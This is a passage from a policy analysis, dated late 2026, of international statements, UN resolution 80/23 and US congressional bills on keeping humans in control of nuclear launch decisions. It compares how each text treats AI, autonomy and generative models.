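The Trump administration has reaffirmed the American policy. Vaddi cited a Pentagon spokesperson who said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to employ nuclear weapons, and that the department was not considering a change. The administration's report to the 2026 NPT conference also indicates support for this policy. Both statements are unilateral, so they show that Washington still accepts the principle, but not that it regards the exchange with Xi as a commitment to China.

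The two governments have begun talking about AI again. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the dialogue mainly as a way to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares the two governments' readouts of Xi's September 2026 visit to Washington. China recorded that "AI must be kept under human control", which the article treats as an echo of 2024. The United States announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. None of the passages the article quotes mentions nuclear weapons. Unlike the Lima sentence, the Chinese phrase names the technology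 and leaves out the function, so it would cover a chatbot in a warning centre but not a relay-based launcher.

In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an AI incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach both leaders. The incident channel would help them avoid mistaking a malfunction for an attack, but it would not limit what either side automates.

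Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, where they and Vladimir Putin also announced a three-way dialogue on nuclear risk. On 20 November Bessent said that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A nuclear strike is surely a major military operation, so the agreement would cover it. The agreement would also reach far beyond nuclear weapons, but "involved" is a weaker requirement than "control". Its only public basis is Bessent's interview. VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

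## Has any later international text singled out generative AI?

No international text since September 2024 appears to have singled out generative AI. Since then, governments have adopted a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, met at two summits on military AI and issued national statements. The publicly available texts refer to "artificial intelligence" as a whole or name no technology. The UN resolution comes closest to an exception, because its preamble mentions "hallucinations".

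### Resolution 80/23

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control on 1 December 2025, on a proposal by Mexico. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually cited as resolution 80/23, demands in its first operative paragraph that "human control and oversight is maintained" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until states have eliminated the weapons. The demand applies to all such systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology", so it covers a launcher built from relays as well as a neural network.

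In the second paragraph, which is about AI only, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on command systems "that integrate artificial intelligence", if they have not already done so. The policies should affirm that these systems will stay under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". A state that owned a copy of Perimeter with handwritten rules could truthfully publish such a policy if it did not count the rules as AI, though it would still be defying the first paragraph. In NPT usage, "nuclear-weapon States" means the five recognised powers, so on a strict reading the Assembly did not ask India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea to publish anything.

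The Assembly applied human control to systems, whereas France, the United Kingdom and the United States had applied it to critical actions in 2022, and Biden and Xi to a decision. This makes the resolution broad in one respect. A radar tracker or an image classifier in the warning network is part of a command and control system, so no government can exempt it by calling its work uncritical. But control over a system may not mean much control over its parts. Officers who can overrule a warning network have oversight of it even if they never check the classifier's labels.

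The resolution also covers only the nuclear systems themselves. A language-model summariser on an ordinary intelligence network is arguably not part of nuclear command and control, even if its summaries reach the president's advisers. The 2022 joint statement would cover those summaries if somebody judged them critical to informing a decision on nuclear use. General Shanahan thinks AI will almost certainly be used in these neighbouring systems, so this gap is serious.

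Most readers will take "initiate decisions" to mean ordering a launch, and the preamble supports that reading by mentioning the "decision to launch" among the most sensitive stages. Read literally, though, the phrase could also cover starting the process that leads to a decision, for example if a warning system automatically convened the first conference of officers. It seems unlikely that the drafters wanted to forbid that.

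The resolution comes closest to mentioning generative AI in its preamble, where the Assembly expresses concern that the "inherent technical limitations" of AI, including malfunction, intrusion and biases in training data, could produce "hallucinations and flawed, inaccurate or misleading outputs". People mostly use "hallucination" for confident-sounding falsehoods from language models, so the drafters probably had those models in mind. But they wrote about AI systems in general, and a preamble explains a resolution without adding any obligation. The reference to training data also fits only machines that learn, so the drafters seem to have been worried about machine learning. The rule in the first paragraph nevertheless covers every kind of machine.

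The preamble also changes the earlier pledges slightly. The Assembly took note of the 2024 American and Chinese affirmation and placed it "in the context of the development of artificial intelligence technology in the military field", which the affirmation's own sentence does not mention. It also took note of the 2022 promise but, for unclear reasons, credited it only to France and the United Kingdom, although the United States had submitted the same working paper. The preamble therefore records only the narrower American commitment, on the decision to use nuclear weapons, and omits the one on informing and executing that decision.

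General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so even a paragraph that begins with "Demands" does not bind anyone.

### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The United Nations recorded 118 votes for the resolution, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had earlier approved the draft by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the eight opponents in the committee: Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained. No state with nuclear weapons voted for the resolution, which Mennesson and Harjani (2026) call unsurprising in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

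The three Western nuclear powers gave their reason in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), a joint statement of 31 October. They said the draft "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI applications, and in the next sentence they repeated their 2022 promise. So they were not objecting to human control as a principle, and they did not complain that the term "artificial intelligence" was too broad or vague.

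The text's paragraph on the opportunities of AI may not answer the three governments' objection. It covers verifying and supporting disarmament and reducing risk, but not better early warning or more time for a president to decide. Former US officials such as Chris McGuire and Pranay Vaddi hope AI will bring those two benefits, and if the three governments share that hope, their vote makes more sense. They may also have disliked a demand that covers whole systems, since their own promise extends only to critical actions, but they did not say so.

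The United States has a wider objection to international texts on military AI. On the day it adopted resolution 80/23, the Assembly also adopted a more general resolution on AI in the military domain, by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, which had voted for a similar text in 2024, voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". France and the United Kingdom neither opposed the general resolution nor abstained on it.

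The American complaint is relevant to any proposal to name generative AI in a pledge. The delegation said it did not want rules about a technology, and a pledge about one type of model is plainly such a rule. A pledge that people will decide on nuclear use can be presented as nuclear policy.

The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session in the last paragraph of resolution 80/23. India spoke about it in the First Committee that October. If the timetable matched that of 2025, the full Assembly would vote on any successor resolution in early December 2026.

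### Two summits on military AI

A series of summits on responsible military AI has produced a second set of texts. The Seoul summit of September 2024 ended with a "Blueprint for Action" that called it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement, and repeated the 2022 wording on informing and executing nuclear decisions. The document is about military AI, but the nuclear sentence does not name a technology. About 60 states endorsed the blueprint, which is not legally binding. According to the Arms Control Association, they included Pakistan and the three Western nuclear powers. Pakistan thereby accepted that human control should extend to the information behind a nuclear decision. China did not endorse the document.

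Support had shrunk by the next summit, in Spain in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, according to a Reuters report in Asia Financial. France and the United Kingdom signed, but the United States and China did not. The signatories agreed to 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Reuters mentions no principle on nuclear weapons or on a particular kind of AI, but the report is short and could easily have left one out.

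Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. Others hesitated because of tensions between the United States and Europe. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. It is unclear how much each reason counted. If general principles on testing and training were too specific for most governments there, a list of forbidden model types would presumably have won no more support.

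### The 2026 NPT conference and national positions

The 2026 NPT review conference ended in May without consensus, so there is no agreed outcome document, which could have included language on AI shared by all parties. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the First Committee noted this failure in an October resolution on nuclear abolition. The only conference texts to examine are those that states and groups of states submitted on their own account.

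Russia's national report is the most interesting of these because Moscow has signed neither joint pledge. In an unofficial translation quoted by the Arms Control Association, Russia says it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons". It adds that the highest military and political leaders exercise strict oversight. "The field of nuclear weapons" covers about as wide a range of functions as possible, and the sentence does not name any technology. But "a decisive role" allows machines to play other roles, so the sentence is compatible with Russia's automatic early-warning system.

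In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China said that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. This is close to what its UN ambassador said in March 2024, so the position seems stable, but it differs from the sentence Xi agreed to in Lima. The white paper's wording applies to weapons, nuclear or not, which leaves out warning networks and language-model summarisers, and China can decide which weapons are "relevant". Responsibility is also weaker than control, because a government can hold an officer responsible for a strike that a machine effectively chose.

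India has made two statements that differ in scope. In February 2026 its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Taken at face value, this would include decisions on alert levels and deployment. On 19 October Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, told the First Committee that the use of AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions". According to News India Times (2026), he then said India espouses the principle that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans". This covers only the decision to use the weapons, and "espouse" is weaker than "will". In the same statement India said it was ready to turn its policy of no first use into a multilateral legal arrangement, but the newspaper reports no such offer on human control.

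Pakistan commented in writing on a UN resolution of December 2024, the earlier version of the general text on military AI. It said some states had committed to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It supported this principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. The word "meaningful" appears to be Pakistan's addition, since neither joint pledge contains it.

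| Text | What people keep | Over what | Technology named | Accepted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | "human control and involvement" | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Military AI, as the subject of the document | About 60 states, including France, Pakistan, the UK and the US |
| Pakistan's comment to the UN | "meaningful human control" | Decisions on nuclear use | None in the sentence | Pakistan |
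| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "ultimate responsibility" and human control | "All relevant weapons systems" | None in the sentence | China |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | AI, as an included case | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons |
| Spain summit, February 2026 | Human responsibility | AI-powered weapons | AI | 35 states, including France and the UK |
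| Indian statement, February 2026 | "human control" | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | None in the sentence | India |
| Russian NPT report, 2026 | "involvement and judgment" in "a decisive role" | "The field of nuclear weapons" | None in the sentence | Russia |
| Indian statement, October 2026 | The decision itself | Use of nuclear weapons | AI, in the sentence before | India |

The nuclear-armed states in this table agree on very little beyond the word "human". They differ on what role people should keep and what it should apply to. They have not publicly argued about which kinds of AI matter, and there is no evidence that any of them proposed the term "generative AI" and had it rejected.

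### Russia's objection to undefined terms

Russia has already published an argument that would also apply to the term "generative AI" if anyone proposed it for a treaty. In a comment on the UN resolution of December 2024, Russia called human control over weapons with AI technologies an important constraint and said the person who decides to use force bears the responsibility. But according to the Arms Control Association, it opposed putting several popular phrases into international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law. These included "meaningful human control", "explainability", and wording about the degree of human involvement or about judgement that suits the context.

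The same is true of "generative AI". A Russian negotiator could ask whether the term covers an image classifier built on a generative model, or a multimodal agent that outputs only a threat score, and would find no answer in any treaty. This is a real risk because if a ban rests on an undefined category, each government can decide that its own system falls outside the ban, and other governments will have no agreed test for challenging that decision.

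But Russia does not apply its standard evenly. In the same comment it relies on "human control" and "AI technologies", which also have no settled legal definition. It mostly rejects qualifiers, such as "meaningful" or "context-appropriate", that would place stricter requirements on states. Russia may object more to the stricter requirements than to the missing definitions. In its NPT report, it uses the words "involvement and judgment", which are quite close to the phrases it had rejected. This is not strictly a contradiction, because Russia objected to such words in international agreements, and the report is a national statement that only Russia will interpret.

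Negotiators could meet the Russian objection by defining "generative AI" in the treaty, as they often do with technical terms. The objection is a reason to define the term carefully, but it does not prove that the term is unusable. Adding a definition would make the negotiations harder, because delegations that have failed to agree on what "control" means would have a second definition to negotiate, for a technology that changes faster than they usually work.

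Leaving the term out would not satisfy Russia either. A treaty requiring "meaningful human control" over nuclear use, in Pakistan's phrase, would name no technology but would still contain the first expression on Russia's list. Plain "human control" has the best chance of being accepted, because four of the five recognised nuclear powers have used it about nuclear weapons and the fifth, Russia, has used it about weapons with AI, but it is also the least specific wording about what a government must do.

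### The Shenzhen declaration

A joint text with Russia seemed possible in November 2026. Before Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, Pravda.Ru reported, citing the South China Morning Post, that the three countries were seeking an agreement to maintain human control over decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would have extended the Lima sentence to Russia, which has the best-known automated launch system. Pravda.Ru is a weak source, and it describes resolution 80/23 loosely, saying that the Assembly called for "exclusive" human control, a word the delegates did not use.

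The published text does not contain the reported commitment. Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) gives the declaration of 19 November in four points, none of which mentions AI or human control. The leaders committed themselves to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum products and said the International Criminal Court must not abuse its jurisdiction. In the fourth point they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) describe the same contents in a Reuters report, *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting*.

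Nobody has publicly explained the omission. The three governments may have disagreed about the wording or run out of time, or the talks may never have progressed as far as the press believed. Even the reported version would not have settled the question of generative AI, since it concerned human control over decisions and named no type of model. The new dialogue on nuclear risk is an obvious place to try again, but the leaders set no date for it and did not say whether it would cover AI.

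## What would US bills on autonomous nuclear launch prohibit?

The international texts are all political statements or recommendations, but an act of Congress would bind the Pentagon, and a later president could not withdraw it with a memorandum. Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed several bans on machines launching nuclear weapons, but by early December 2026 Congress had enacted none. It had passed one short section on the subject, in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which states a policy but does not prohibit anything.

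Some of the nuclear provisions apply to "artificial intelligence" and others to autonomous weapons of any kind, but none singles out generative AI. They also differ in which steps between warning and launch they reserve for people.

### The 2023 bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, Ken Buck and Don Beyer introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act on 26 April 2023 as H.R. 2894. Senator Ed Markey sponsored the Senate version, S. 1394. Congress never enacted either version, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, though some press accounts describe the ban as existing law.

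The sponsors mention AI in the title and in the "sense of Congress", a formal statement of opinion with no legal effect. In the U.S. House of Representatives' published text, it states that a decision to launch a nuclear weapon "should not be made by artificial intelligence". The binding clause does not mention AI. It would stop the government from spending federal money to use "an autonomous weapons system that is not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for such a launch.

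Its scope depends on two definitions:

- An "autonomous weapons system" is one that can "select and engage targets" by itself once someone has switched it on. The sponsors took this from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons.
- "Meaningful human control" is human control of the selection and engagement of targets, and of "the time, location, and manner of use".

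Neither definition depends on how the machine works. A launcher built from relays can meet the definition of an autonomous weapons system as easily as one that runs on a neural network. The fixed-rule launch system needs no operator once activated, so the natural reading is that the bill would have banned its use.

A Pentagon lawyer could still have argued that the launcher selects nothing and only fires at targets people have already picked, since planners would probably have chosen them long before a crisis. The Pentagon has a separate category for weapons like that, the semi-autonomous weapon system, which is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a later bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, closely follows the Pentagon's definition and counts a weapon as semi-autonomous even if the machine controls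 the "timing of when to fire". This makes sense for a homing missile, but an automatic nuclear launcher that controls the timing makes most of the launch decision.

The 2023 sponsors clearly wanted a human to control the timing of a launch, since they listed timing in their definition of meaningful human control. But that requirement applies only to systems that count as autonomous. They could have covered other systems too by barring any launch that no human had ordered.

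The bill would not have affected AI that only gives advice. A language-model summariser is not a weapons system, even if a president reads only its summary before ordering a strike. The clause on selecting targets also covers only autonomous weapons, so the bill would have allowed the multimodal agent to rank strike options as long as a person chose among them. If the agent could also send the order, the agent and the missiles together might count as an autonomous weapons system.

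The bill's definition of "meaningful human control" is also circular. It defines the term as "human control" of certain things, so the word "meaningful" adds only a list of what people must control. Under this definition, an officer who approves a machine's choice of target after two seconds' thought has arguably controlled the selection. The bill also did not specify which human must have control, so a colonel could have met the requirement instead of the president.

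The ban applied to using an autonomous launch system, so the Pentagon could probably have kept developing one. This matters less than it might seem, because a launcher that nobody may lawfully switch on would not deter anyone. But a government willing to ignore or repeal the law in a crisis could still use it.

The sponsors' findings draw on two separate debates, which helps explain why the title and the clause do not match. Several come from humanitarian law and the campaign against autonomous weapons, including a Human Rights Watch argument that robots lack compassion and cannot understand the worth of human life. Others quote nuclear policy, including the Nuclear Posture Review. The binding clause follows the weapons debate and leaves out the review's promise about "informing" the president's decisions, so the bill would have written into law only a small part of the nuclear policy it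 quoted.

### Directive 3000.09 and its rewrite

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires a special review of certain autonomous weapons, but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase about human judgment has lacked a clear definition.

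The directive is internal policy, so the Pentagon can change its definitions without asking Congress. The 2023 sponsors guarded against this by using the definition "as in effect on the date of the enactment". If the bill had become law, a later secretary of defence could not have narrowed the nuclear ban by rewriting the directive.

The bill would have frozen the Pentagon's definition only once it became law, and Congress never passed it. If a member reintroduced the same clause in 2027 and it became law, it would adopt whatever definition the Pentagon was using on the day of enactment.

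President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to revise the directive. If the revision excluded weapons that a person supervises, for example, any later law that borrowed its definition would exclude them too. Gillibrand's bill avoids this problem because it sets out the definition in its own text and expressly includes supervised systems.

The rewrite followed months of pressure to remove restrictions on military AI. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered a policy requiring AI vendors to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". Liang reads this as a sign that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints. Soon afterwards the Pentagon acted against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop some of its own limits. Some senators understandably wanted the limits in a statute, although the president's order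 did not require a looser definition of autonomy.

Hegseth's policy also makes the statutes more important. If vendors must allow every lawful use, they can no longer set their own limits, so the only limits are the law and the government's own policy. No US statute appears to forbid the military from letting an AI system launch a nuclear weapon.

### Section 1638: policy without a ban

Congress came closest to prohibiting autonomous nuclear launch in December 2024, with section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a public database of AI laws and policies, gives the section's heading, which is about using AI "to support strategic deterrence". The heading fits the text, which begins with what AI could do for the nuclear forces.

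Congress welcomes three uses, provided that they are "considered". AI and machine learning could strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient to reduce the risk of collateral damage, and improve the modelling that scientists use to maintain the stockpile. Congress also calls for "particular care" to keep these tools from making the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise.

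In the passage on early warning, Congress welcomes AI that makes the warning networks more secure, which might mean software that detects intruders. Congress does not clearly endorse a neural image classifier that decides whether a flash on a satellite image is a missile launch. The passage on planning is broader. In a section about strategic deterrence, "planning processes" must include planning for nuclear strikes, so Congress has encouraged the use of AI when staff prepare options for the president.

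Under the one-sentence policy statement that follows, AI efforts "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The statement lists three ways AI could do so: by affecting how the weapons function, by affecting the validation of messages from command authorities (for instance, if a tool for checking launch orders accepted a false one), or by undermining "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use.

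"Positive human actions" means that someone has to act before the weapon is used, and it is not enough that nobody objected. A system that carried out the president's order automatically unless an officer stopped it within a minute would break this principle, even though a human would be on the loop. The 2022 joint statement's wording, "control and involvement", is less clear about that case.

However, the principle applies only to "execution". Congress assumed that the president decides and did not address what the president reads beforehand. The summariser and the image classifier can inform the decision without affecting any positive human action in carrying it out. The multimodal agent could also write the president's briefing, but could not transmit the order and set off the launch by itself.

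The policy concerns only AI, so it does not directly cover a launcher made of relays. Congress enacted a statement that AI should not weaken "the principle" that people must act before any nuclear launch, but it did not enact the principle itself. Still, Congress refers to the principle as something that already exists, and the principle is not about AI, so one could cite the section as evidence that Congress believes it.

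Section 1638 also contains no ban, limit on funds or penalty, so nobody has a way to enforce it. AGORA's summary says the section "requires" positive human actions to remain intact, but the text uses the weaker "should". The section is still useful to someone arguing inside the government against an automatic launcher, because it is declared US policy and stays in force until Congress changes it. An official who ignored it would probably face hostile questions at a hearing rather than a court case.

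### Slotkin's bill

Several senators, nearly all of them Democrats, proposed firmer rules in 2026. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, S. 4113, is the simplest. Her office's one-page summary, *AI Guardrails Act*, lists three Pentagon uses of AI that the bill would prohibit: launching or detonating nuclear weapons, domestic mass surveillance, and lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement.

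The summary calls for the armed forces to adopt AI "at speed and at scale", including in planning, but Slotkin wants the nuclear ban because she thinks the decision to launch should stay "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". That wording names the president, unlike the 2023 bill and the Lima sentence.

The ban and the stated reason for it differ slightly in scope. The reason is about who decides, but the ban is on using AI in the launch or detonation, so it would also apply if a president made the decision and then let an AI system carry it out. Read very literally, the ban might also cover a neural network that routes the launch message or steers the missile. The word "machines" in the explanation suggests a rule for any technology, whereas the ban covers only AI. The summary mentions no waiver that would let the Pentagon set the nuclear ban aside, although a one-page summary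 might well omit one.

### Gillibrand's bill and nuclear targeting

Gillibrand introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, S. 4656, on 2 June 2026. Section 6 would bar the Department of Defense from using AI to select nuclear targets or to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, a different range of functions from those covered by the other bills' bans. The bill takes its definition of AI from an existing statute.

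The ban on selecting targets also applies to the preparation of strike options. It would very likely stop the multimodal agent from producing a ranked list of options, since choosing between options largely means choosing between sets of targets. It might also stop the image classifier from finding mobile missile launchers for the target list. The same classifier could still be used to watch for an incoming attack, because the bill does not ban AI in early warning. The summariser is a borderline case, because an officer who asks it for a digest of reports on an enemy base and then puts the base on the target list has arguably used AI to select a target.

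Gillibrand's bill would let AI interpret warnings but not help choose targets. This is an odd line to draw, because warning systems have produced false alarms, as with the training tape in 1979, and a false alarm could lead a president to order a launch. Gillibrand might reply that choosing what to destroy is a moral decision in a way that detecting a missile is not, and that target lists shape the options a president sees. Those are reasonable arguments for human judgement over targets, but they don't require a complete ban on AI assistance. Such a ban would also conflict with section 1638, in which Congress welcomed AI in planning because it might reduce collateral damage.

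The ban covers selecting targets and executing a launch, but not the decision to launch. Suppose an AI system concluded that the country should fire one of the pre-planned strikes, and human crews carried out its order without anyone reconsidering. The ban would not apply, because people would have chosen the targets and executed the launch. Section 4 of the bill fills this gap with a general policy that AI may support decisions on the use of force but "may not substitute for accountable human judgment". That policy is somewhat weaker than a prohibition, and someone who reads only the section containing the ban will miss it.

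Section 4 also describes human control in more detail than anything else in these bills or in the international pledges. Each approved high-risk application would need an identified person, or chain of people, accountable for the decisions. Those people would need training in how the system fails, the "practical ability" to override it or switch it off, and, where technically feasible, access to the information behind its outputs.

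### Exceptions in Gillibrand's bill

The bill's exceptions need careful reading because one subsection contains three bans, covering nuclear uses, surveillance of people in the United States, and autonomous weapons.

Most of the bill's exceptions do not apply to the nuclear ban. Section 6(d) exempts certain weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a base against incoming attack, but only from the ban on autonomous weapons. Section 8 also applies only to that ban. It lets the secretary ask Congress to authorise a specific autonomous weapon by joint resolution, and the authorisation would expire after three years. Neither section would let the Pentagon use AI to select nuclear targets, and the bill contains no presidential waiver.

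All three bans are subject to section 6(b), which permits AI for cyber defence, for force protection and counterintelligence, and for uses to which "the person concerned" has consented. The consent exception makes no sense for a nuclear strike, so the drafters were presumably thinking of surveillance when they wrote the list. The force protection exception could cause some trouble because it allows AI to identify and assess a specific threat to a military installation, such as an enemy missile battery. The Pentagon could use AI to find the battery in order to protect a base, and a planner could later add it to a nuclear target list. The drafters probably did not intend to allow this, but the bill does not rule it out.

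More strangely, section 3 creates a process for approving something that section 6 forbids. The process covers "high-consequence" uses of AI, and the first one listed is selecting nuclear targets or executing a nuclear launch. An official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the joint chiefs would have to approve each use in writing, after realistic testing and a legal review, and the Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before the first use.

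The U.S. Senate text does not explain why the same use appears in both the ban and the approval process. The drafters may have wanted a safeguard in case the ban was removed during negotiations, or they may have combined two drafts. The ban should prevail, because "may not" is clearer than an approval process that mentions the same use. But a future secretary who wanted AI in nuclear targeting could argue that the approval process allows it, and the sponsor could prevent that argument by deleting one line.

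The bill would also cover a relay-based launcher, though not through its nuclear ban, because such a launcher is not AI on most definitions. It would normally count as an autonomous weapon system, which the Pentagon could not develop or field without an exception. A launcher with pre-selected targets might escape this rule, because the bill exempts semi-autonomous weapons and lets them control when they fire. The secretary would still have to certify that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over its use of force. It is hard to see how anyone could honestly certify this for a launcher designed to work after its commanders are dead.

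Gillibrand has a separate term for the largest AI models, "frontier artificial intelligence model", but uses it for contractors' reports of security incidents, not for the nuclear ban.

### The Senate committee's version

The wording with the best chance of becoming law comes from a bill that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on 8 June. Two days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2027. Liang reports that the draft's rules on autonomy and AI largely follow the Coons–Reed bill, and that the Republican majority accepted them into the base text. The committee also used parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Kelly aimed to keep human authority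 over lethal force.

The committee's nuclear clause would prohibit using autonomy and AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang calls this prohibition categorical. It combines the two approaches to technology scope by naming both AI and autonomy. If "autonomy" has its usual meaning in Pentagon policy, the clause covers both a relay-based launcher and a multimodal agent that orders a strike on its own. Naming AI in the prohibition also avoids the mismatch in the 2023 bill, which mentioned AI only in the parts with no legal effect.

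The clause covers only the decision itself, so it is closer to the sentence Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima than to the 2022 joint statement. The radar tracker, the image classifier and the summariser could all still inform that decision. The agent could also draw up the target list, because the committee did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on AI in targeting.

The clause is stricter than the Lima sentence in one respect. The senators referred to the launch of "a nuclear weapon", so each launch, not only the first, seems to need a human decision. Pranay Vaddi's distant scenario of autonomous strikes under one general approval would probably violate this clause.

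Unlike the Nuclear Posture Review, the Senate clause would let an automatic system call off a launch, because "initiate" doesn't cover decisions to stop. This is probably the right choice, since a machine can weaken deterrence by wrongly stopping a strike but can kill millions of people by wrongly starting one.

A ban on autonomy in the decision to initiate a detonation might, read literally, cover a warhead's fuze. The fuze sets off the explosion automatically, for example at a certain height, and nobody on the ground approves that moment. No sensible official would read the ban that way, since the human decision came earlier, at launch. Drafters could rule out that reading by stating that the clause does not apply to fuzes that work as the person who ordered the strike intended.

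The rest of the committee's framework applies to military AI and autonomous weapons in general. Systems would have to let operators supervise and intervene, include a fail-safe manual control, and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon's testing office would test them in realistic conditions, although Liang notes that the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also wants a central record of failures and near misses. These rules might limit how much people come to rely on AI near nuclear decisions, but the committee wrote them for the use of force, not for briefings or warning.

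The committee used the term generative AI in sections about chatbots for staff, but referred to AI and autonomy in the section on nuclear launch. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which reproduces the reported text, has one section on how the Pentagon's "generative artificial intelligence platform" affects its workforce and another on which models the platform should include. A further section aims to help the department use AI agents "at scale and speed". The committee has not explained the difference in wording, but it makes sense. The kind of tool matters for the workforce because officers who let a chatbot write for them may lose the skill, whereas the concern in a launch decision is that a person makes it, whatever kind of AI is involved.

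### Where the 2027 act stands

The House Armed Services Committee's version, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (H.R. 8800), is less specific about autonomy. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the issues the Senate bill covers. Liang describes it as more deferential to the department and mentions no nuclear prohibition in it. If negotiators chose the House approach, the Pentagon would in effect set its own limits, in the directive it was already rewriting on the president's orders.

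Both bills met opposition for reasons unrelated to AI. The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version a week earlier for the same reason. House Republicans had also tied the bill to a disputed measure on voter identification. On 23 July senators withdrew the motion to take up their own bill, according to the legislation-tracking service BillTrack50.

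The November elections left less time, because Democrats will control both chambers from January. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the future of the defence act "uncertain and politically complicated". Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that the leaders of the two armed services committees were working on a negotiated text by the end of November. Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* mentions reports that party leaders might combine the act with a bill to fund the government. Current government funding runs out on 11 December.

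The negotiators had almost finished by 4 December but had not published their text. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, Eastland reported for Bloomberg that they expected to release it within days and that both chambers still had to pass it. It is therefore too early to say what wording on nuclear weapons survived, if any.

There is some reason to expect the Senate clause to survive. Members of both parties on the committee accepted it, the administration says it already follows the principle, and Congress has passed a defence act every year for about half a century. But negotiators could easily drop it, since the administration can argue that there is no need to ban something nobody plans to do. If this Congress ends without an act, all the 2026 bills will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in January, with Democratic majorities that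 would probably be more sympathetic. Section 1638 would remain in force either way.

### The texts compared

The table shows the nuclear provisions as of early December 2026. It includes Directive 3000.09, whose rules are about weapons in general, because several of the bills borrow from it.

| Text | Function covered | Technology named | Human requirement | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill, binding clause | Launching; selecting or engaging targets for a launch | Any "autonomous weapons system" | "Meaningful human control" | None; never enacted |
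| 2023 bill, sense of Congress | The decision to launch | AI | AI "should not" make the decision | None; never enacted, and only an opinion |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Use of force by weapons in general | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Pentagon policy; rewrite ordered in June 2026 |
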